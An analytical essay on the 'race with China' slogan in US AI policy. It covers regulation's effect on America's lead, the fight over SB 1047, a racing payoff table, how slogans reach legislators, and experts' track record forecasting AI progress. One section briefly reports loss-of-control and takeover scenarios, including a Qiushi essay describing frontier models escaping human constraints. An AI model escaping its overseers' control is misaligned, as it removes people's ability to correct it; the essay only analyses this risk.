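Suppose that the United States is $L$ months ahead and that a new law slows its developers by a share $s$, while Chinese developers keep the pace both had before. The lead then lasts for

$$t = \frac{L}{12s}$$

years. With Epoch AI's average gap of 7 months, a law that slowed American developers by 5% would take almost 12 years to use up the lead. At 25%, it would take a little over two years. In practice the lead would last longer, because Chinese companies copy and distill American models and would have less to learn from if American progress slowed.

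A transparency law is unlikely to cost close to 5%. If a developer hired 100 people at $350,000 each just to comply with SB 53, it would spend $35 million a year, about what Anthropic spent on compute every eight hours in the third quarter of 2026. A law that required official approval for each model would cause longer delays. But even a three-month wait before every release would reduce the lead by three months in total, not three months per model, as long as companies could keep training and using new models internally.

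Other kinds of regulation could matter more. American companies invoke China when they ask for an end to state AI laws, but also when they ask for faster construction of energy infrastructure and freer use of copyrighted data. The argument is strongest for energy, because a shortage of electricity directly limits compute. Copyright law can also be costly. Anthropic settled a lawsuit over pirated books for $1.5 billion, 1,500 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

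### The fight over SB 1047

California's SB 1047 was the first American bill to require AI companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. It would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to undergo yearly outside audits. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose violations led to serious harm.

Opponents of the bill made two predictions in 2024 that can be compared with later events. A campaign website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer. OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

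Governor Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, so its effects can't be observed. Chinese developers kept up even without the bill in force, and DeepSeek released R1 less than four months after the veto. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited R1 in welcoming the end of President Biden's executive order, which he said had "hamstrung" American companies. But the order's reporting requirements applied to hardly any general-purpose models at the time, so it is hard to see how they could have held the companies back.

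SB 53, the lighter law in force since January 2026, allows a partial test of the opponents' predictions. That April, CAISI judged DeepSeek's V4 to be about eight months behind the best American models, and Chan told Congress that American models had a clear overall lead. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion that year.

None of this proves that SB 53 did no harm. Investment might have grown even faster without it, and such a strong boom would hide a small effect. The boom also doesn't prove that SB 1047 would have been harmless, because SB 53 doesn't require the audits or shutdown ability that SB 1047 would have. A more sensitive test would compare developers just above and just below SB 53's thresholds. If compliance is a serious burden, we would expect some companies to stop their training runs just short of $10^{26}$ operations.

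### Whether the first to arrive keeps the lead

Much of the slogan's urgency comes from the idea that the first country to build a sufficiently powerful AI system would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead that no rival could overcome. Sheehan told Thompson that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent holds a version of this view, in which a China with superintelligent AI could destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the United States permanently subservient. If being first brought only a temporary advantage, a delay of a few months would be mainly a commercial problem.

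For that to happen, AI progress would have to speed up sharply once AI systems did the research. The rival would have to be unable to copy or steal the results for some time. The leader would have to turn its better AI into overwhelming power before anyone could respond, and keep that AI under control.

The faster AI improves, the more a lead of a given length matters. When effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a country that is 7 months ahead has about four times as much of it as its rival. If AI systems compressed a year of such growth into a month, the same 7-month lead would give it $12^7$, or about 36 million, times as much. But if the rival could copy each advance after one month, the factor would be only 12. The argument depends on how much AI can speed up its own development and how long a company can keep a breakthrough secret, and nobody has measured either under those conditions.

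Past experience is a poor guide to how long a lead in AI would last. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for just four years. In open-weight AI, Meta's Llama models were the standard until Alibaba's Qwen models overtook them in popularity. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 cites research by MIT and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in which Chinese open models made up 17.1% of worldwide downloads over the past year and American ones 15.8%. But American companies have stayed ahead in the most advanced models for years. None of these cases involved a technology that could rapidly improve itself.

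Sheehan doubts that superintelligence would give any country a decisive advantage, and says nuclear security specialists find the idea hard to accept. Such an advantage would require a reliable way to disable another nuclear power's missiles and submarines almost at once, and a single failure could be catastrophic. A leader might be unwilling to take that risk even with much better AI.

A country that lost control of its AI would gain nothing from being first. In November 2026, *Qiushi* itself published a warning about losing control, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* by 青 (2026). The essay describes signs that frontier models are escaping human constraints, and says AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and might threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative.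 jacquesthibs cautions that it may be the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

Without calling for a slowdown, the essay supports giving industry room to experiment, along with safety limits that nobody may cross. It also criticizes unilateral export controls for splitting the global AI supply chain. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks the essay warns of. A new version of China's AI safety framework, released that month, names loss of control as a danger, as the policy specialist Nicolas Miailhe points out in an interview by 张 (2026), *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*.

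The claim that regulation means losing a race with China is wrong as an argument against laws like SB 53, which is how policymakers have mainly used it. It would be more plausible against a law that stopped or greatly slowed large training runs in only one country.

### How belief in a race can start one

In conversations about AI safety, Thompson often hears that America must slow down but can't unless China does, and that China won't. Sheehan agrees that the two countries' companies are in something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which, whatever the other side does, each side does better by racing, although both would be better off if both held back. But the situation could also be one in which each side would gladly hold back if it could rely on the other to do the same. The table gives made-up values of each outcome for the United States.

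| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The US holds back | 4 | 0 |
| The US races | 3 | 1 |

Racing alone is worth only 3 here because a rushed victory brings more danger than a safe tie. If that number were 5, racing would always pay, and the table would show a prisoner's dilemma. With 3, the best choice depends on the probability $p$ that China will race. Racing is better for the United States if

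$$3(1-p) + p > 4(1-p)$$

which is true when $p$ is above one half. If China has the same values and the same suspicion, both countries race and both find their suspicion confirmed, although they could have had the outcome they both liked best. Ó hÉigeartaigh has called the race for a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly because of this risk.

There is some evidence that American talk of a race affects China. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published an AI action plan that opens by describing a race for "global dominance." A Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. The effect of the chip controls is clearer, since Chan told Congress that they had pushed Chinese leaders to prioritize making chips at home.

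But ignoring a real rival can also do harm. In the table, the worst outcome for either country is to hold back while the other races. Chan doesn't believe Beijing's goal is AGI, yet he wants the United States to keep its lead in frontier models and to keep American technology away from China's military. If American companies stopped, DeepSeek and others would probably continue. Chorzempa says Chinese companies see themselves as fast followers and expect to build on American work on alignment and security, so a pause would at least leave them with less American work to build on.

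Miailhe told Zhang that if either country refuses to be bound, others have little reason to slow down alone. He suggests that the two governments start by jointly monitoring and responding to AI incidents and bring in other countries later. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for communicating about incidents, according to ifeng.com. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", and Bessent said they wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. Promises like these can lower each side's estimate of $p$ only as far as each side can check what the other is doing.

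## How slogans reach policymakers and why they last

Few officials have time to work out what drives AI, so they mostly take their slogans from other people. Two of the six are fairly easy to trace. The claim about population and data reached Washington through a businessman's bestselling book, and several researchers who saw compute as a source of leverage went to work in the White House.

### Kai-Fu Lee's book

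US senators read advance copies of Lee's *AI Superpowers* in 2018, according to The Wire China. The book reached number six on the *New York Times* bestseller list, and news outlets and conference organizers soon sought Lee out. He wrote that in an age when data was the new oil, China was "the new Saudi Arabia", a claim that needed little argument for readers who already accepted the slogan about oil.

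The book's timing also helped. In 2017, the year before it came out, China published its national AI plan, and Chinese start-ups attracted almost half of the world's AI funding, more than American ones for the first time. Lee offered a simple explanation for events that were already worrying policymakers in Washington, so it is hard to know how much difference the book itself made.

People who repeated Lee's argument tended to leave out its conditions, such as his warning that a second breakthrough would probably favor the United States. By 2021, officials still saw China as a serious rival, but their alarm no longer depended on data, the reason Lee had given. The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". Transformer lists the commission's main recommendations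 as more money for research, a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and AI companies, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. None of these would have done much about an advantage in data.

### From a think tank to the White House

The compute argument reached policymakers without a bestseller, through people who took government jobs. Ben Buchanan published *The AI Triad* at CSET in 2020 and was the White House's special adviser for AI when he spoke at the December 2024 event transcribed in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). According to Transformer, which cites a report by WIRED, a few people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy did the key work on the October 2022 chip controls. They included Buchanan; Tarun Chhabra, who also became a White House technology adviser; and Jason Matheny,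 who had studied threats to humanity's survival at Oxford and worked at Schmidt's commission.

Philanthropy helped build this network. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gets its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and tries to prevent global catastrophes, funded CSET and RAND. It also funded the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Transformer discloses that its main funder is the same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving.

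Researchers who join the government can explain what they meant, so an argument should lose fewer of its conditions this way than through a bestseller. Later findings may still come too late. CSET published its survey of AI researchers, most of whom were more concerned about talent than compute, in 2023, when the first controls were already in force. (The survey says little about the frontier models that the controls target.)

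Career histories also can't show what the government would have done without these people. Schmidt's commission had already recommended controls on chipmaking equipment, and an administration that favored such controls may have hired people who agreed.

### An experiment with 7,300 legislative offices

Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, political scientists at Purdue University, ran a field experiment on what gets legislators' attention, described in *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* (2023). In late 2021, they and an AI think tank emailed all of the more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States. Each office received one of six messages at random. Each message contained a story, expert information or, for the control group, only background on the think tank, and presented AI as either an issue of economic and international competition or an ethical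 one. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked through to a fact sheet or story, or registered for or attended a webinar that December. Compared with the control group, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. They concluded that stories were just as effective as expert information.

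Those percentages are relative increases. If 10% of the control group had responded (a made-up figure), expert information would have raised the share to 12.8% and a story would have raised it to 13.4%, so most offices would have ignored any version of the email.

Because the messages were assigned to offices at random, the differences probably come from the messages. But a click shows only that someone, possibly an assistant, was curious. It doesn't show that anyone believed the message, remembered it a month later or changed a vote, and people also click on things they disagree with. The control email's link led only to the think tank's website, which gave readers less to be curious about. All six messages came from the same nonpartisan organization, so the result may not apply to a story from a lobbyist.

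A slogan is much shorter than any of these messages, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about slogans. It is good evidence that a story can get an official's attention about as well as facts can, so it doesn't support the common complaint that politicians prefer stories.

### What officials do with evidence

Other studies have measured how officials respond once they have seen the evidence. In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (2021), the political scientist Nathan Lee surveyed local and state policymakers across the United States. He presented established expert findings on three policy debates, chosen so that some findings would suit Republicans and others Democrats. He compared officials with one another and also tracked how individual officials' answers changed. Both methods showed that officials moved toward the evidence, in their beliefs and in the policies they preferred,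 whether or not it suited their party.

*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) tested whether information can lead legislators to cosponsor a bill, which is a public act, unlike changing an answer in a survey. Adam Zelizer worked as an unpaid intern for a group of legislators in a Southern state who were interested in veterans' affairs. As he explains in the Niskanen Center's podcast *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), he prepared briefings on 16 real bills and randomly chose four for each of about 75 legislators. Each legislator got a short research report and about 15 minutes of discussion. About one in 20 of the legislators he talked to became a cosponsor who otherwise would not have.

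Zelizer calls this effect modest, and few people opposed the bills. Even popular bills could fail. A bill to stop students in military training from losing part of their scholarships was the kind nearly everyone likes, but it failed because it would have cost the state perhaps half a million dollars.

Slogans therefore probably last more often because nobody brings officials a correction they can use than because officials refuse to listen. Correcting slogans about AI is harder, because experts still disagree about much of what the six slogans claim, whereas Lee could show officials findings that experts agreed on.

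### Fit with existing worries

Officials also pick up a phrase more readily if it fits what they already care about. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) analyzed 63 US government documents on AI strategy from 2016 to 2020. Many mentioned ethics in general terms, but the events and statistics they cited as reasons to act were overwhelmingly about the economy and foreign competition, which are also the subjects of "data is the new oil" and talk of a race with China.

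Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, studied how such ways of presenting AI spread between the public and Congress. He used about five million tweets about AI by members of the public and the messages about AI that Congress produced from 2017 to 2020. One of his methods, vector autoregression, tests whether one group's past messages help to predict the other's. In its simplest form, the equation for Congress is

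$$c_t = a + b\,c_{t-1} + d\,p_{t-1} + e_t$$

Here $c_t$ is how much Congress talks about one aspect of AI, such as its economic side, in period $t$, $p_{t-1}$ is how much the public talked about it in the previous period, and $e_t$ is the error. If $d$ is clearly above zero, Congress tends to talk more about that aspect after the public does, even allowing for what Congress was already saying.

Schiff found that Congress's attention to AI followed the public's when people wrote about the economic side of AI, but not when they wrote about ethics. This method can't prove that the public influenced Congress, because the same news might reach the public first and Congress a little later. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if Congress mainly picks up what fits its existing concerns.

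State legislators had somewhat different concerns. In the email experiment, they engaged with the ethical messages as much as with the ones about competition. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports a survey from the same winter in which 73% of legislators said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern and should be taken more seriously in innovation. Only 129 legislators answered, about 2% of those invited, and those worried about AI may have been the most likely to reply.

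Supporters of a law that Idaho passed in 2019 changed their argument in response to opposition. The bill dealt with software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. Supporters first argued that such software could be racially biased, and opponents replied that the problem was theoretical. The sponsor then stressed that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor, and dropped a requirement to show that it was free of bias. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the new version unanimously. Because the argument and the bill changed together, it is unclear which change won the votes.

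### Who gains from the race with China

Samm Sacks told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The examples in the table, also from Transformer, show how many different requests people have attached the word to.

| Who | What they wanted | How China came into it |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI, a data-labelling company | More military spending on AI | Its chief executive told a House subcommittee that China was outspending the United States |
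| Anthropic | Tighter chip controls | Its chief executive warned that China could overtake the United States if it built powerful AI first |
| Nvidia | Looser chip controls | It argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world |
| OpenAI | Faster construction of data centers, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules | It mentioned China more than 30 times in one submission to the White House |
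| American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds | No patchwork of state AI laws | Its chief executive argued that such laws would let China "surge ahead" |

Anthropic and Nvidia wanted opposite policies on chips, so officials can't have chosen between them based on the idea of a race alone. Access to the right person may matter more. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) describes how Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, bypassed the bureaucracy and made deals directly with President Trump. When a reporter asked about selling China a weaker version of Nvidia's B300 chip, Trump replied, "I think he's coming to see me again about that."

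Some people promoted the idea of a race for reasons other than profit. Many supporters of the chip controls feared that whichever country built AGI first would dominate the world permanently, and some of the institutions they worked for received money from a foundation whose main concern was catastrophe. Motives can also be mixed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a widely read 2024 essay that the survival of the free world was at stake. Shortly afterward he started a hedge fund that invests mostly in energy companies, chips and data centers, and that reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. He may well believe what he wrote. These motives don't make the claim of a race false, but they gave many people a reason to keep repeating it.

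Researchers disagree about who is mainly responsible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who considers the story of a race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The paper attributes much of the lobbying to the technology industry and compares this with past cases in which groups with privileged information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) puts more weight on government officials and policy commentators, who regard AI as vital to national security because it has both civilian and military uses. The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* names both the technology industry and the defense establishment as the loudest voices.

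Some evidence suggests that companies that mentioned China to officials were telling them what they already believed. In January 2025 Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation they had with President Biden's senior officials "came back to China". Officials can still doubt a particular claim about China, though. Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

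Lobbying records show who invoked the race with China and what they wanted, but not how much they changed policy, because lobbying isn't randomly assigned. The email experiment comes closest to testing Sacks's rule, and its messages about competition did no better than those about ethics. But the emails went to state legislators, who have little to do with foreign policy, so the rule could still be right about Washington.

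The lobbying has spread beyond Washington. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, May 2026) cited a WIRED report that a group backed by technology figures had paid influencers to make videos presenting China as a technological threat.

### Busy legislators and trusted colleagues

Christian Fong, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, once read bills before Congress to see how he would vote. He said on the Niskanen Center podcast that he couldn't decide on about three quarters of them, even though he knew his own opinions well. An old theory holds that members of Congress deal with this by following colleagues who know the subject and usually agree with them.

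Fong tested the theory with members who joined a committee mid-session, typically because another member had died, resigned or moved. Most members get their committee seats right after an election, when much else in Congress changes too, so these late appointments make it easier to isolate the effect of one person's new expertise. Colleagues who had often cosponsored the new committee member's bills voted with that member on the committee's subjects about four more times over the session. They had already agreed on about 73% of votes, which left little room for an increase.

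Zelizer found something similar when he repeated his experiment in 2016. Legislators in that state shared offices, and their assistants sat together in one room and talked all day. Briefing one legislator also made the office mate more likely to cosponsor the bill, and this indirect effect was about 60% as large as the direct one. Zelizer expects the indirect effect to be smaller on contested issues, where legislators are already better informed.

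These two studies are the strongest causal evidence that claims spread through trusted colleagues. Zelizer's briefings were careful, but a legislator who relies on an office mate can't easily tell a careful claim from a careless one, so an outdated slogan could spread the same way.

Claims also lose their caveats as people repeat them. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024. At the first, Altman said he hoped AI would one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but added that OpenAI's systems couldn't do this yet. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses".

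In Leach's reading, senators take up the technology industry's ideas about AI and drop the qualifications. Some of her examples fit less well. An Nvidia executive told the third hearing that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, but Senator Cory Booker had used the same image at the first. Both men may simply have used a familiar phrase. Leach interprets what people said and doesn't test who influenced whom, so her evidence is stronger for the loss of qualifications than for its cause.

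A phrase that both parties accept is especially likely to go unchallenged. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how Republicans and Democrats agree that the United States must not let China dominate AI. They disagree about whether regulation would help or hurt. A Democrat who wants safety rules can argue that they promote innovation, and has little to gain from questioning the race with China.

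National politicians may also bring such phrases to the states. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from CSMaP, a research center at New York University, reports that state legislators respond to national politicians as well as to people in their own states, especially politically engaged partisans. The underlying study, *Bottom Up?*, used more than 122 million tweets. Like Schiff's study of Congress, it is better at showing who raised a subject first than who persuaded whom.

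It is uncertain whether lack of time makes policymakers rely on slogans. Some state legislatures meet for only about a month a year, while others have many full-time staff. Schiff and Schiff found that better-equipped legislatures engaged much more with their emails, whether these contained stories or expert information. A shortage of staff therefore seems to reduce engagement with both. But staffing wasn't assigned at random, so other differences between the states could also explain this result.

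### Late news and no penalty

News about AI can be slow to reach Washington. In *Mr. DeepSeek Goes to Washington* (2025), Brian Chau, who had founded an AI start-up, recalls that nobody there mentioned DeepSeek to him in 2024. He estimates that common knowledge among researchers and companies takes around two years to reach Washington. He also remembers people there believing that China was two years behind in AI, a much larger gap than Epoch AI estimated.

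This is one advocate's recollection, and Chau used the episode in his newsletter, From the New World, to argue for more funding for American AI research. But the political scientist Amy Zegart also says, in the Hoover Institution's *China's AI Breakthrough*, that DeepSeek's success caught the US government unprepared. It caught investors unprepared too, as the fall in Nvidia's shares showed.

Chau complains that people in Washington kept talking about export controls and infrastructure even after DeepSeek's success in January 2025. That isn't necessarily a failure to learn, since DeepSeek's success with legally bought chips didn't refute the case for controls. A slogan can last because nobody has noticed the evidence against it, but also because that evidence is weaker than it looks.

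Laws can keep a claim in use after its first sponsor has dropped it. President Biden's compute threshold outlasted his executive order because California and New York put the same number in their own laws. Copying a threshold saves a legislature work and spares companies a second standard, but the new law then depends on the same assumption as the original about how compute relates to danger.

People who make a claim seldom have much reason to withdraw it. James Lewis of the think tank CSIS joked to The Wire China that nobody can announce that China will be the AI superpower and then say, "Oh sorry, just kidding." Kai-Fu Lee's forecast that China would catch up with the United States in AI by 2023 failed, but in 2024 he still spoke at events in Davos, Singapore and Riyadh. By then he also had his own Beijing AI company, valued at $1 billion.

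Lee is only one case, and his reputation did suffer somewhat, since The Wire China's article was largely about his failed forecast. To find out whether people lose influence over policy when their claims fail, researchers would first need claims precise enough to be proved wrong. Unlike Lee's forecast, "the new Saudi Arabia" has no date by which it should come true.

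## How well experts have predicted AI progress

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years collecting expert claims precise enough to be proved wrong. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He asked them, for example, whether a ruling party would lose seats or a country's growth would speed up. For most questions, the experts gave a probability to each of three outcomes, roughly no change, an increase or a decrease. In total, they answered about 27,000 questions and gave more than 82,000 probabilities.

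On average, the experts did little better than someone who gave all three outcomes the same probability, and worse than simple formulas that extended recent trends. Specialists were no more accurate in their own fields than well-informed people from other fields. The way experts thought mattered more, and those who explained most events with one big idea did worse than those who combined many smaller ideas and readily admitted exceptions. This is a reason to be wary of slogans, since they usually express one big idea.

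Later forecasting tournaments had more encouraging results. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started a contest in forecasting world events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Tetlock and his collaborators called the most accurate 2% of their forecasters "superforecasters". Many stayed ahead in later years, so they hadn't just been lucky. Brief training, teamwork and combining people's answers also improved accuracy. But most of the contest's questions covered a year or less, and AI policymakers usually have to look further ahead.

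### How to score a forecast

Many tournaments use the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and someone who answers at random scores about 0.33.

If the true probability of the event is $q$, the score to expect is

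$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term on the right is zero only when $p$ equals $q$, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe. The second term is due to luck, and because of it even a perfect forecaster scores badly on events that are close to a coin toss. A score therefore means little until we compare it with someone else's on the same questions.

### The 2022 tournament

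The Forecasting Research Institute, which works with Tetlock, ran a tournament from June to October 2022 on threats to humanity. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. Most of the 172 questions are still open, but the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38.

One of these questions was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3%, and the AI experts 8.6%. Their Brier scores are therefore

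$$(0.023 - 1)^2 \approx 0.95 \qquad (0.086 - 1)^2 \approx 0.84$$

Both scores are very poor. If AI had failed, they would have been 0.0005 and 0.007, and the difference between the two groups would have been too small to notice.

The table adds three benchmarks on which language models did much better than the forecasters expected. MATH consists of competition math problems, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. For the Brier scores, each result counts as a yes-or-no event.

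| Outcome | Superforecasters | Brier score | AI experts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH result | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| MMLU result | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| QuALITY result | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |

Events with a probability of 2.3% sometimes happen, so one surprise wouldn't prove much. Four in the same direction are harder to excuse, but they aren't four independent mistakes. The same general improvement in language models raised all the results, so anyone who underestimated it in 2022 was bound to be wrong on every row.

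The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among climate experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the climate experts 0.60 million. In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The AI experts may therefore have done better partly because specialists tend to be optimistic about their own field.

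### What AI researchers expected

The longest record comes from surveys of people who publish machine learning research. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 round, which 352 researchers answered, 21% of those invited. The main question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a milestone called "high-level machine intelligence". The table gives the year by which the combined forecast put the chance of this at 50%.

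| Survey | Year with a 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

The 2019 figure comes from *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which used a slightly looser definition, and the last two from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). (AI Impacts' *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) gave a preliminary figure of 2059 for the third round.)

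The predicted date hardly moved for six years, as we would expect if AI was improving about as fast as researchers had thought. Then it moved thirteen years closer between two surveys a year apart, with the release of ChatGPT in between. A large revision after surprising news is reasonable, but a government that had planned around 2060 would have had to abandon its plan within a year. When the 2019 team resurveyed a small group from the 2016 survey, the group's combined date had moved later, from 2062 to 2076, though a shift that size could have been chance.

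The answers also depend on the wording. In 2016, some researchers were asked in how many years there would be a 50% chance of it happening, and their median answer was 40. Others were asked how likely it was to happen within 40 years, and their median answer was 30%.

Nobody can score a forecast for 2047 yet, but the 2016 researchers also gave dates for 32 narrower milestones. Levermore (2023) judged that 10 of these had happened by February 2023, while the researchers' probabilities implied about 9. Their Brier score was 0.21, where lower is better. It would have been about 0.27 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and about 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner.

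The researchers look less impressive when compared with someone who expected 9 of the 32 milestones but had no idea which, and so gave each a probability of 28%. That person would have scored about 0.22. The researchers therefore got the overall pace right, but knowing which tasks were harder improved their score only a little. Levermore's method was somewhat unfair to them because it rounded most probabilities down. The judgments about which milestones had happened were also partly subjective. In Levermore's assessment, AI had moved faster than expected in writing text and code and slower in games and robotics. For example, the researchers had given robots an even chance of folding laundry as well as people within five and a half years, but robots couldn't do so by then.

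### Mathematics in 2026

One of the 2016 milestones was that AI would come up with theorems worthy of top mathematics journals and prove them. The median researcher gave this a 10% chance within 10 years and a 50% chance within 50 years (around 2066). About 10 years on, AI has proved such theorems, but it isn't clear that it has also come up with them.

In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof, found by an internal AI system, that the equations for the motion of fluids can break down, along with a version that a computer can check (*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, OpenAI, 2026). The proof solves one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven and the most famous problem in mathematics.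 *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of code and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs.

Forecasters had considered this unlikely. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys more than 330 computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from the AI industry, along with 60 superforecasters. The experts gave a median probability of 20.4% that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Clay problems by 2030, and the superforecasters gave 20.5%. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median answer to *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered and the question required AI to work independently.

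People closer to the work were surprised too. OpenAI put its system to work on all six open Millennium Prize problems on September 1, a week before it announced the solution. "We didn't expect it to solve any," its researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made one of the better forecasts, though he had an obvious interest in optimism. He said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. His timing was about right, but the solution came from OpenAI.

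LEAP's forecasters may still score well, because the Clay institute accepts a solution only after it has been published in a suitable outlet, at least two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, noticed the rule and gave the 2027 version of the question a probability of 2%. That forecast will almost certainly score very well, even though AI has solved two of the problems. For 2030 he gave 40%, twice the panel's median. If the institute takes a long time to recognize the solutions, as it did with the only problem solved earlier, which took seven years, a forecaster who misjudged AI's progress could outscore one who predicted it correctly.

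### Benchmarks and adoption

The evidence that experts expect too little of AI on benchmarks is strong for 2022 but weaker for people who have followed AI closely since then. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores a survey that 421 people answered around the start of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better than people by 2030. These were their median forecasts for the end of the year:

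| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, finding security flaws | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
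| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

This group was roughly right on benchmarks, overestimating some results and underestimating others. They did worst on Cybench, partly because many didn't extend the existing trend and partly because they expected companies to hide alarming results. OpenAI raised its rating of how much its models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, which the forecasters had given only a 30% chance of happening.

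By 2026 even forecasts made with fresh data could be out of date within weeks. From April 20 to May 11, LEAP asked for forecasts of the longest software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. The best result when the survey opened was an hour and a half. Experts forecast 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and members of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on May 8, less than three weeks after the survey opened, the testing organization METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model, which was already most of the increase experts had expected by the end of the year.

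Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of environments that people can solve. Frontier models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize foundation launched it in March 2026. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. A forecast that AI would pass 90% by the end of the year would therefore have been right or wrong depending on the setup, which few people would have thought to specify.

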